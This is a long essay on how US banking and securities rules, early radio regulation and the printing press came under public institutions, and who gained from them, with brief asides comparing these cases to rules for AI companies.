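| Disclosure by companies selling securities, 1933 | Buyers with no reliable information | Still in force |
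| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 1934 | Rigged prices and unsupervised exchanges | Still in force, with a large gap for derivatives after 2000 |

### Why a sound bank could fail

Suppose a small-town bank has 1,000 depositors with $1,000 each. It holds $100,000 in cash and has lent out $1 million, so it owns $1.1 million and owes $1 million. Then a rumour spreads that it is in trouble. The first 100 people in the queue take all the cash. The bank has to sell its loans quickly, at only 80 cents on the dollar, which raises $800,000 and pays the next 800 people. The last 100 get nothing, although the bank could have paid everyone if they had not all withdrawn at once.

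Even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound should therefore withdraw their money if others seem likely to. Insurance removes the reason to withdraw. The first federal limit, $2,500 per depositor, would have covered everyone in this example, and if there is no run, the insurance fund pays nothing.

Insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money. Maues, in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, attributes the failure of earlier state insurance schemes partly to this problem, called moral hazard, and partly to local banks all facing the same local risks. Congress tried to limit the danger by banning interest on checking accounts and letting the Federal Reserve, the central bank, cap interest on savings. Banks could then no longer attract deposits with high rates and take big risks to pay for them. The first cap was 3%, well above what most banks were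 paying, according to EBSCO's *Banking Act of 1933 Reorganizes the American Banking System*.

Deposit insurance is good evidence that the public influenced the rules. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days to stop a panic, and Maues reports vast public support for insurance afterwards. Large banks opposed it because they expected to subsidise small ones, and Roosevelt threatened a veto. Senator Carter Glass, who had opposed insurance for years, urged him to give way. Small rural banks also lobbied hard for it, so public support was not the only pressure.

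The separation of commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell new shares and bonds, had less to do with bank failures. A bank in both businesses had a conflict of interest, because it could pass a bad debt on to its customers by selling them bonds of the company that owed it money. But the economist Eugene White later found that about 26% of national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, compared with about 7% of those with large securities businesses. These were bigger banks, which probably explains some of the difference, but securities dealing did not cause most of the failures.

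The Securities Act of 1933 made companies publish audited accounts and other facts before selling securities to the public, and let buyers sue over false statements. It didn't require officials to judge whether an investment was good, so a company could sell shares in a hopeless mine if it described the mine honestly. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies listed on an exchange, banned price manipulation and created the SEC to enforce both laws. It also let the Federal Reserve limit how much investors could borrow to buy shares. An investor who puts up $100 and borrows $900 loses the whole $100 if the shares fall by 10%.

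### How the Pecora hearings helped turn a crisis into law

More than three years passed between the crash and the first of these laws. Glass introduced a banking bill in January 1932, but it stalled. The Senate began to investigate Wall Street that March. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)* describes eleven months of little progress, in which bankers refused to hand over records and witnesses dodged questions. Richard Whitney, the New York Stock Exchange president who later went to prison for embezzlement, told the senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *Pecora and the Public*.

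In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor. He subpoenaed the banks' internal records, studied them with his staff, and then questioned famous bankers in front of the press. Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, admitted that he earned over $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. The bank had also raised $50 million by selling its own shares. Without telling the buyers, it moved money to its securities company to take over Cuban sugar businesses after loans to them had gone bad.

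An investor named Edgar Brown testified that National City's salesmen had persuaded him to exchange $225,000 of government bonds for a portfolio that became nearly worthless. When he tried to sell, they shamed him into holding on. Mitchell resigned soon after his own testimony. J. P. Morgan Jr. turned out to have paid no personal income tax for three years, and his bank used "preferred lists" to give favoured clients special deals (ThinkAdvisor, 2007). The new Democratic majority's own allies were questioned too, including John Raskob, who had led the party's national committee (Levin Center, *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash*, 2025).

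Much of this conduct was legal, which strengthened the case for new laws. Hundreds of people wrote to Congress about the 1934 bill, and one man from San Mateo, California, asked the committee's chairman to "make it more drastic". The Senate Historical Office credits the hearings with producing much of the evidence behind the 1933 and 1934 Acts. The hearings' effect is hard to separate from that of the banking panic and the new president, since all three came at almost the same time. But the hearings did at least give legislators specific abuses to ban while voters were paying attention.

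### Four quiet decades

Bank failures fell sharply after these reforms and stayed low for about forty years.

| Period | American bank failures |
|---|---|
| 1921–1929 | About 600 a year |
| 1930–1933 | About 2,300 a year |
| 1945–1974 | Fewer than 10 every year |
| 1980–1994 | About 110 a year |
| 2008–2014 | About 70 a year |

The figures before 1934 include some banks that closed and later reopened, but those banks can't account for such a large difference. The country also went from 1933 to 2008 without a panic that threatened the whole financial system.

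Other causes may explain much of the postwar stability. Fast growth after the Second World War made loans easier to repay, and banks came out of the war with large holdings of safe government bonds. Governments also limited the movement of money between countries through capital controls, which prevented the sudden outflows that have set off many banking crises. Almost no country had a banking crisis between 1945 and 1971. West Germany had none, even though its banks freely combined lending with securities business, so the separation of the two in the United States is an unlikely explanation for American stability. Canada had no deposit insurance until 1967, yet none of its banks failed in the 1930s, probably because it had a few large banks with branches nationwide.

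The case for deposit insurance itself is stronger. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, long before the postwar boom, although the weakest banks had already closed and the government had put money into many of the survivors. In 1985 depositors in Ohio and Maryland rushed to withdraw their money from savings institutions that had only private insurance, while depositors at federally insured ones mostly left theirs in.

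### Ways around the rules

The cap on interest did little harm while inflation was low. By 1981 the government was paying about 14% on Treasury bills, its short-term debt, but a bank could pay only 5.25% on an ordinary savings account. Rich people could buy the bills directly, but small savers mostly couldn't, because the Treasury had raised the minimum purchase to $10,000 in 1970, partly to stop them from taking their money out of savings institutions.

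Money-market funds, which first appeared in 1971, offered a way around the cap. A fund pooled small sums, bought Treasury bills and short-term company debt, and let people withdraw at any time. It worked much like a bank account, but with no cap on interest and no insurance. These funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to over $200 billion in 1982.

Congress responded by loosening the rules on banks. A 1980 law began to phase out the caps and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. A 1982 law let savings and loan associations, which had mostly made home loans, lend much more to businesses. Many were already insolvent because they paid depositors high rates while earning low rates on old mortgages. Their deposits were insured and their owners had little left to lose, so the owners had good reason to take big risks. Over a thousand associations failed, costing taxpayers about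 $124 billion. Congress then strengthened capital requirements and made regulators close weak banks sooner.

The Federal Reserve began letting banks' sister companies deal in more kinds of securities in 1987. In 1998 Citicorp, the successor to Mitchell's National City Bank, merged with Travelers, which sold insurance and securities. Existing law gave the new company only a few years to sell the businesses it wasn't allowed to keep. Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999, which let the company keep those businesses.

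In 2000 Congress exempted most derivatives traded outside exchanges from regulation. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that oversaw futures trading, had asked in 1998 whether this market needed rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC opposed her.

### Who gained from deregulation?

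*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares finance with other private industries, excluding farming, from 1909 to 2006. Before the reforms of the 1930s, finance workers earned over 50% more than other workers. By 1980 they earned about the same, and by 2000 their advantage was almost back to its 1930 level. Education explains some of this gap, but after adjusting for it, finance workers still earned about 50% more by 2006. Top executives in finance earned about 250% more than top executives in other industries.

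To test whether the rules were responsible, Philippon and Reshef built an index:

deregulation = B − S − C − I

B is the share of Americans living in states that let banks open branches freely. S, C and I measure the separation of commercial from investment banking, the caps on interest, and the separation of banks from insurers. These three each run from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (full restriction), so the index runs from −3 to 1. Changes in the index over five years account for 23% of the variation in how relative pay changed over the next five years, and 40% of the variation in how relative education changed.

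Computers seem to explain less of the rise in finance pay than deregulation does. Finance firms invested heavily in computers from the 1960s, but relative pay didn't rise until after deregulation began, and it had been just as high in the 1920s. But the link between deregulation and pay weakens when Philippon and Reshef account for the growth of international investment. They also estimate that riskier pay explains about half of the rise in the average premium. The same technology apparently had very different effects on pay under different rules. This supports the optimists' view that institutions matter, although here institutional change favoured people who were already well paid.

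### The crisis of 2008

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed after heavy losses on property. The oldest money-market fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, had lent it $785 million. When the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents on the dollar, investors ran on it and then on other funds, much as depositors had run on banks in 1933. The Treasury had to guarantee the funds within days. Money-market funds, which had grown by avoiding one of the 1933 rules, had brought back the kind of run that deposit insurance was supposed to prevent.

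The government also rescued the insurer AIG, which couldn't pay what it owed on derivatives it had sold to protect other firms against losses on mortgage securities. The exemption of 2000 had left that market almost unsupervised. The repeal of 1999 is harder to blame. Lehman was a separate investment bank, which the 1933 Act would have allowed, and many of the worst mortgage lenders had little or no securities business. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued, however, that the repeal spread an appetite for risk from investment banks to ordinary ones.

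On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bailout after callers had overwhelmingly urged members to vote no. Share prices fell by about 7% that day, and on 3 October the House passed a revised version. Voters still had all their formal rights, but the banks had far more leverage than they did, because the banks' collapse would have hurt nearly everyone.

### Dodd–Frank and the rollback

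The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 brought many derivatives under regulation, restricted banks from trading on their own account, and created an agency to protect consumers. It also required stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether large banks could survive a severe recession.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly by phone and computer, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, but the government covered them. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it had lost money when interest rates rose sharply, and the stress tests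 of the time mainly simulated recessions.

Regulators have since loosened the rules further. The Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September to average stress-test results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) says this makes it more accountable to the public. Anyone may comment, but banks have far more staff to do it and far more money at stake.

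The main dispute is over capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. A 2023 plan would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by a double-digit percentage. Regulators withdrew it in March 2026 and proposed three new rules, which the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes. Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) reports that a final vote is due on 10 December and cites official estimates that requirements would fall by 4.3% for banks owned by large regional groups and by 7.1% for banks with under $100 billion in assets.

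Supporters of looser limits have a serious argument. Gayed writes that the 2023 plan threatened to push lending into private funds that regulators barely supervise, which is roughly what the interest caps did in the 1970s. Looser limits may also help markets work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, says banks have used the room created by an earlier change to hold more government debt (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

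### Obsolete or abandoned?

The old rules may have become outdated. This is largely true of the interest caps, which had come to hurt small savers and could not have made sense at 14% interest, however much political support they had. It is partly true of the separation of commercial and investment banking, since other countries managed without it. The Federal Reserve may be learning from such cases. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed is considering adjusting the fixed dollar amounts in its own rules every five years.

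Obsolescence can't explain the derivatives exemption, because Congress was keeping rules out of a growing market rather than removing old ones. It also doesn't explain why Congress removed the interest caps without insuring money-market funds or setting capital requirements for them. Someone has to write and defend the replacement for an obsolete rule, and by the 1980s most voters had stopped thinking about bank runs.

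Deposit insurance has survived with little campaigning because millions of people would immediately notice its removal and most banks want it too. Capital requirements lack that kind of support, and rules about how AI companies test their models may lack it as well.

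## How was radio brought under public rules, and whose rules were they?

Congress regulated radio within seven years of the first regular broadcasts in 1920. It acted largely because stations had begun to interfere with one another's programmes, whereas it wrote the financial rules of the 1930s only after a national banking panic. Many station owners wanted the government to step in, and the biggest of them benefited from the rules that followed.

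### Why stations drowned each other out

A radio receiver picks out a station by its frequency, the number of waves the station sends each second. If two stations use the same frequency, the receiver plays both at once. If their frequencies differ slightly, the waves also combine to make a new tone. Stations at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 cycles per second, for example, produce a steady whistle at 1,000 cycles per second. American stations therefore needed frequencies about 10,000 cycles per second apart, which allowed only 96 channels, and the United States left six of those to Canada.

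Putting stations far apart only partly prevents interference, because after dark these waves bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of miles. A station can therefore spoil reception in towns where nobody can make out its programmes. Raising its power can help a station overcome interference, but this gives its rivals a reason to raise theirs.

The Radio Act of 1912 let the secretary of commerce license stations, but Congress had written it mainly for ships. Herbert Hoover, who became secretary in 1921, assigned wavelengths and hours to broadcasters anyway and kept asking Congress for a better law. In 1923 a court ruled that he couldn't refuse anyone a license.

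Zenith, a radio manufacturer, then challenged the rest of Hoover's authority. Its Chicago station was allowed to broadcast only two hours a week, so it moved to one of the Canadian channels, and the government prosecuted. In 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled that Hoover could not impose conditions that Congress hadn't provided for. The acting attorney general soon agreed, and according to the Federal Judicial Center, stations could then ignore the frequency, power and hours in their licences.

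More than 200 new stations started in less than a year. Time's *Radio* describes the "howls of heterodynes", whistles caused by interference, and the angry protests from listeners. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) reports that by 1927 there were 732 stations trying to use 90 channels, about eight per channel.

### A licence instead of a property right

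Broadcasters themselves petitioned the government to restore order, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Radio Commission*. Macmillan's *The Radio Act of 1927* reports that manufacturers, engineers, network executives and listeners also demanded action.

The Radio Act of 1927 created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could decide who broadcast, on what frequency and with how much power. A licence lasted up to three years and gave its holder no ownership of the channel. To renew it, a station had to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress borrowed from public utility law (EBSCO) and did not define. A station that let one candidate for office speak had to offer rivals the same opportunity.

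The Act also barred the Commission from censoring programmes. This ban was hard to reconcile with the power to refuse renewals, as the case of John Brinkley showed. On his Kansas station, Brinkley diagnosed listeners from their letters and prescribed medicines on which he earned a fee. In 1930 the Commission refused to renew his licence. A court upheld the decision the next year, ruling that judging a station's past conduct was not censorship. Brinkley moved to a more powerful transmitter just across the Mexican border.

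Congress had an alternative to licensing. In November 1926 an Illinois court ordered a newcomer to keep its distance from the frequency of the Chicago Tribune's station, which had used it first. The economist Thomas Hazlett argues that courts could have built up property rights in this way, and that Hoover let the disorder grow to get the law he wanted. Within weeks of the ruling, Congress made stations sign away any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett may be right that courts could have ended the interference, but private ownership would also have favoured the stations that got there first and left the public with less say over what they did.

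The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated telephones and telegraphs. The act kept the 1927 rules for broadcasters almost unchanged.

### Who lost their place on the air

Many early stations belonged to colleges, churches, unions and city governments. In *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), the historian Robert McChesney argues that the Commission handed the airwaves to commercial broadcasters with very little public debate. In 1928 the Commission reserved 40 of the 90 channels for one powerful station each at night, and most of these went to affiliates of the two new networks, NBC and CBS. It made many smaller stations share channels and divide up the hours.

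The Commission reasoned that there was no room for every school of thought to have its own station. It considered a station that sold time to anyone to be serving the general public, and one run by a union or a church to be serving only its own group. It therefore limited WCFL, the Chicago Federation of Labor's station, to daytime broadcasting, when most union members were at work. A college with a few hours of airtime a week had to hire lawyers and engineers to defend those hours whenever a commercial rival asked for them.

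The Commission also refused to give stations to small towns such as Jeannette and Greensburg, near Pittsburgh, which the media historian Bill Kirkpatrick says "radically curtailed public access to the airwaves". Local clubs and volunteers had produced much of early radio, but their neighbours now listened to programmes made in the city.

In 1934 supporters of non-profit radio asked the Senate to set aside a quarter of all channels for it. The Senate rejected their amendment by 42 votes to 23. McChesney estimates that non-profit stations accounted for about 2% of broadcasting time by then.

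There is also a case for the other side. Educational institutions obtained 202 licences between 1921 and 1936 and held only 38 by 1937, but many had given up before the Commission existed, because stations were expensive to run and few people listened to lectures. Educators also disagreed among themselves, and some preferred free time on a network, which could reach the whole country. The Senate amendment would have let non-profit stations sell advertising, so its opponents could fairly ask how much those stations would differ from commercial ones. Listeners also clearly enjoyed the networks' comedies and dance bands.

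These points explain why non-profit radio would have stayed small, but not why the Commission moved the remaining non-profit stations to worse hours and frequencies, which made it harder for them to find an audience or raise money. McChesney has good grounds for saying that the public never chose between the two systems. No election was decided by the question, and most listeners had no obvious reason to raise it once the interference stopped.

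### The fairness doctrine

In 1949 the FCC adopted the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. Even if only a few people could own a station, the rule might let others get their views heard.

The best-known dispute over the fairness doctrine began in 1964, when the preacher Billy James Hargis used a 15-minute programme on a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, to accuse the journalist Fred Cook of Communist links. Cook demanded free time to reply and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to provide it, and in 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC. The doctrine was written to protect listeners, but Democrats had also been using it to make right-wing programmes expensive to broadcast, and their party had supported Cook's work.

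The Fairness Doctrine probably reduced political argument on the radio as well as balancing it. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, explains that a station that aired three hours of partisan talk might have to give another three to the opposing side, which could be much less popular. Most stations played music instead. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law in June 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

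Over the next decade, the number of talk stations nearly quintupled, and most of the new shows were conservative. To estimate their effect, Pienkny predicted more growth in places where few people listened to talk radio in 1980, because it had more room to grow there. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth shifted towards Republicans by 4.1 percentage points in presidential elections and 5.8 points in House elections, relative to the quarter with the least. Voting in the two groups had not been diverging before 1987. But the estimates measure the effect of talk radio's growth rather than of the repeal itself, and satellites were also making national shows much cheaper to distribute during this period.

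### Britain and Germany

British officials watched American stations multiply in 1922 and decided to license a single broadcaster. Radio manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company that year because people needed something to listen to before they would buy radios. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence. In January 1927 the government replaced the company with a public corporation, the BBC, which had no shareholders and sold no advertising. One organisation could plan all its frequencies, so Britain largely avoided the interference between stations that America had experienced.

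The BBC was not fully independent of the government. During the General Strike of 1926, Winston Churchill wanted to take over its predecessor. John Reith, the general manager, stayed in control but kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air until the strike ended. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". British listeners heard better-funded talks and concerts than most Americans did, but they had no other station to choose.

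German radio also began under the post office, which set up nine regional companies with private investors in 1923 and 1924. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, trace how governments increased their control over it. A central agency soon produced all the political news, and a 1926 regulation banned political content altogether. In 1929 the government began using radio to defend itself against a nationalist campaign to reject war reparations, and it kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered a daily "Government Hour".

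German radio was already under government control when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the next five weeks.

### What listeners did with what they heard

These abrupt changes let Adena and colleagues measure radio's effect on voters. They calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from the transmitters' location and power, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and bad reception. Because transmitters stood near big cities, the researchers controlled for population, distance from a city, religion, occupations and earlier votes, among other things.

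| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 2.6% | No detectable difference |
| September 1930 | Pro-government, with Nazis excluded | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazi campaign | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The absence of an effect in 1928 suggests that places with good reception were not simply less inclined to vote Nazi. The effect also changes direction between 1930 and 1933 when the same year's signal strength is used for both elections, so the change in content must explain most of the reversal. Hitler was already chancellor when the Nazis gained control of radio, so it did not bring him to power, but it did help him afterwards. A moderately stronger signal (one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ) went with 21% more deportations of Jews, which before 1942 often followed denunciations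 by neighbours. In towns with little history of antisemitism, the propaganda backfired.

Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) found in *Transmitting Terror* that radio also helped the Soviet dictatorship coerce people. They estimate that a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with roughly 40% more arrests under Stalin. Their estimate relies on differences in how well the ground carries long radio waves, which were unrelated to politics. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, notes that most households could hear only one station, and that theorists usually expect rulers to use propaganda instead of repression. Courts later reversed more of the sentences from places with strong signals, so officials there may have been arresting people to meet expectations they had heard on the radio.

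Democracies had demagogues on the radio too. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, bought time on a network of American stations and drew about 30 million listeners a week. He had supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but was a fierce critic by 1936. Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021) compared similar counties where hills weakened the signal from Coughlin's stations to different degrees. A signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points, while exposure to stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no such effect. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with about 11% for Fox News in an earlier study. *A Blueprint for Panic* also finds more bank failures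 in counties more exposed to his broadcasts.

Roosevelt won easily anyway, because Coughlin was one voice among many. The broadcasters' trade association, not the FCC, silenced him by adopting a code in 1939 that discouraged stations from selling time for controversial opinions. A private association had decided who could address the country, though few people missed Coughlin, whose antisemitism had become extreme by then.

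The best evidence that radio strengthened ordinary voters comes from the New Deal. Between 1933 and 1935 a federal programme gave out $3.6 billion in emergency relief, and state governors decided how much each county received. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, models a governor who wants votes and has a fixed budget. The votes gained from giving a county another dollar per person are proportional to

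σ × t × f × u′(z)

Here σ is the share of people who hear about the money, t is the share who vote, f measures how many are close to switching sides, and u′(z) is the value of another dollar to people who already receive z. The governor does best by making this product equal in every county. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who already receive twice as much. If 40% of people in one county hear the governor's promise and only 20% do in an otherwise identical county, the first gets twice as much relief per person.

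In 1930, the share of households with a radio ranged from 5% in Mississippi to 63% in New Jersey. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) finds that counties with more listeners received more relief money, after controlling for poverty and unemployment, among other things. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio ownership raised relief spending by about 9%. Rural counties gained most, because newspapers had been slow and costly to deliver there. With a fixed budget, though, a county's extra relief came from counties with fewer radios. Radio gave some voters more influence over governors, partly by reducing the influence of voters who couldn't yet afford a set.

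### Fast rules for broadcasters, slow rules for everyone else

American radio was an early success in improving living standards. About 80% of households had a set by 1940, and it brought farmers weather reports and crop prices as well as entertainment. Its record on formal rights is mixed, because candidates gained a right to equal treatment but citizens lost the chance to start a station without first persuading a commission that they deserved one. Its effect on people's actual influence is the hardest to judge. Listeners in poor rural counties got more from their governors, while unions and colleges lost most of their means of addressing the public. In Germany, people lost both formal rights and actual influence after 1933.

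American radio came under lasting rules about seven years after it was first widely used, and British radio after about five. By comparison, railroads had run in the United States for more than half a century before the Interstate Commerce Act. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission* quotes the magazine *Radio News*, which wrote in 1929 that no federal commission had ever faced so great a task "in so short a span of time".

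Radio was regulated quickly because stations had an unusual reason to want common rules. A station that broke them immediately interfered with its competitors' broadcasts, so the competitors wanted someone to enforce them. Established stations also gained from rules that kept newcomers out. This need not be regulatory capture in the full sense, because listeners wanted clear reception just as much. But one company's AI system does not usually stop another's from working, so AI companies have less reason to seek common rules quickly.

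Rules that required broadcasters to give something up took much longer. The fairness doctrine came 22 years after the Radio Act and lasted only 38 years. Educational stations didn't get a large block of reserved channels until 1945, and those were on the new FM band, when very few people owned a radio that could receive it.

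## What did the printing press cost before new institutions settled?

Printing took far longer than radio to come under lasting rules. The press reached England in 1476, and government censorship before publication continued there, with some gaps, until 1695. During those two centuries, much of Europe went to war over religious ideas that printers had helped to spread.

Johann Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 205 European cities that had a press by 1500. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, certificates that promised to shorten the punishment for sins. His protest grew into the Reformation, which split western Christians into Catholics and several Protestant groups.

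Wittenberg lay in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states. In the Peace of Augsburg (1555), the Empire's rulers agreed that each prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his subjects. The agreement prevented a general war in Germany for about sixty years, but it left out Calvinists, the fastest-growing Protestant group.

| Conflict | Dates | Estimated deaths |
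|---|---|---|
| German Peasants' War | 1524–1525 | Up to 100,000 |
| French wars of religion | 1562–1598 | 2–4 million |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 4.5–8 million |

Hunger and disease killed most of these people. The ranges are wide because many parish records are missing and historians can't easily tell people who died from people who fled.

### How printing made arguments cheap

According to the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins in the 1480s to set and print every twenty pages of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe might have charged one florin to copy the same pages once. The press had a contract for 1,025 copies, according to History of Information's *The First Edition of Plato's Opera*, so the work on each printed copy cost about 1/340 as much. Book prices fell by only about two thirds between 1450 and 1500 because paper was still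 expensive.

A press was profitable only if it sold hundreds of copies, and there were too few scholars to buy that many of every Latin text. Pettegree (2017) writes in *Print and the Reformation* that most early printers went bankrupt. The Catholic Church kept many of the others in business by ordering service books and thousands of indulgence certificates.

Luther gave printers something easier to sell. In the three years after his first protest he published 65 works, many of them in German and about half under eight pages long. Moving finished books was expensive. Dittmar cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, for which transport and insurance cost thirty days of a skilled craftsman's wages. But one copy of a pamphlet could travel to another city, where a printer could reset it and have it on sale in two days. By April 1521 printers had issued 615 editions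 of Luther's works. People who couldn't read could listen to the pamphlets or look at printed cartoons of the pope.

Few printers turned down profitable work for religious reasons. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig printed a manual for the indulgence campaign and, in 1518, the first Catholic attack on Luther. A year later he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg to print for Luther, with better type than the town had.

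Competition made printers more willing to take on new ideas. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) covers European printing from 1454 to 1600 and sorts religious books into more Protestant and more Catholic by the wording of their long titles. Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517. Livelier cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at what happened after a printer died, which often let new firms in for reasons unrelated to religion, and found the same pattern. In an article for LSE, they report that one more printing firm cut a city's book prices by 25%. Cities with more competition were also more likely to pass Reformation laws that set up public schools and help for the poor.

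### Did presses make cities Protestant?

A simple comparison suggests that early presses didn't help spread Protestantism, because cities that had them were less likely to become Protestant than other cities. But printers preferred large cities and cities with bishops, which were harder for reformers to win over. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to separate the effect of the press from these differences. He compared cities of similar size, location and government, then used each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former workers had carried the craft outwards from there and kept the method of casting type mostly secret, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. If being near Mainz affected religion in no other way, any extra Protestantism in those cities came from the press.

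The table gives the estimated rise, in percentage points, in the chance that a city with a press by 1500 was Protestant.

| Year | Comparing similar cities | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

Rubin trusts the last column more because places with many literate clergy probably both attracted printers and resisted reform, which would hide the effect of the press in the simpler comparison. But the two columns differ greatly, and the effect for 1600 disappeared when he used another statistical model. The evidence that presses helped the Reformation spread is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

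Nearly all the variation in Rubin's data comes from the Holy Roman Empire. Dittmar counts 56 cities with early presses in Italy and 40 in Germany, yet Italy stayed Catholic. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern applies elsewhere. Rulers in France, England and the Low Countries banned Luther's writings, and printers there had to disguise them as ordinary Catholic prayer books. Print helped reformers most where a local prince or city council would protect them.

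The press may not have been necessary for a reformed church to survive. Jan Hus made similar complaints in Prague a century before Luther, and a church council had him burned in 1415. His followers then fought off several crusades and kept their own church in Bohemia, all before Gutenberg. But their movement never spread far beyond Bohemia, while Luther's reached much of northern Europe within a generation. The Hussite wars show that Europeans could fight a long religious war without printing.

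### Did printing cause the wars?

The press is harder to blame for these wars, because rulers had plenty of other reasons to fight. When Henry II of France died in a jousting accident in 1559, he left a huge debt and young sons whom rival noble families fought to control. The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt by Bohemian nobles against their Habsburg king. In 1629 the emperor, Ferdinand II, ordered Protestants to return church land they had taken since 1552, which threatened many princes with heavy losses. Catholic France later fought alongside Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs, mainly to weaken a rival dynasty.

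But Dittmar does not treat these wars as outside shocks that happened to hit cities with presses. Print had been critical to the spread of the Reformation, and the wars set Catholic forces against Protestant ones. Most plausibly, printing helped Protestants become too numerous to suppress, which left two armed sides ready to join quarrels over thrones, taxes and land.

East Asia had printing for centuries without wars of this kind. Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) dates movable type in China to around 1000, and printing from carved wooden blocks is older. The oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type is Korean and dates from 1377. Korea's royal government controlled most of the type and printed mainly for officials. China had a large commercial book trade but usually only one emperor, so a printer in trouble with the authorities couldn't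 move to a rival state, as a German printer could. Neither country had a church with a monopoly like the pope's for reformers to break.

This comparison suggests that print was most dangerous in combination with a religious monopoly and many competing governments. The comparison is loose because the regions differed in many other ways. Print could be dangerous in China too. In the 1830s, a failed examination candidate named Hong Xiuquan received a printed Christian tract in Guangzhou. He came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus, and at least 20 million people died in the Taiping Rebellion, which he led from 1850 to 1864.

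### Who gained from the new institutions?

German peasants were among the first ordinary people to use the press for their own demands. In 1525 rebels in Swabia drew up the Twelve Articles, which called for an end to serfdom and for the right of each village to choose its own pastor. Printers produced about 25,000 copies within roughly two months. The lords' armies crushed the revolt, and Luther published a pamphlet urging the lords on. Printing had let peasants in distant villages agree on what they wanted, but it did little to help them against trained soldiers.

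Governments and churches built most of the first new institutions, and they built them to control what people read.

| Institution | Start | Effect on popular power |
|---|---|---|
| Printing monopoly of the London Stationers | 1557 | Narrowed it |
| Papal Index of banned books | 1559 | Narrowed it |
| Legal toleration | 1598 in France, 1689 in England | Widened it for the minorities included |
| Printed newspapers | 1605 in Strasbourg | Widened it where governments allowed |
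| Scientific journals | 1665 in Paris and London | Little direct effect |
| Copyright | 1710 in Britain | Mixed |

Protestant authorities censored too. Nearly all of the Empire's self-governing cities had welcomed the Reformation, yet Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, counts at least 24 printers' ordinances in these cities after 1553, many of which included censorship rules.

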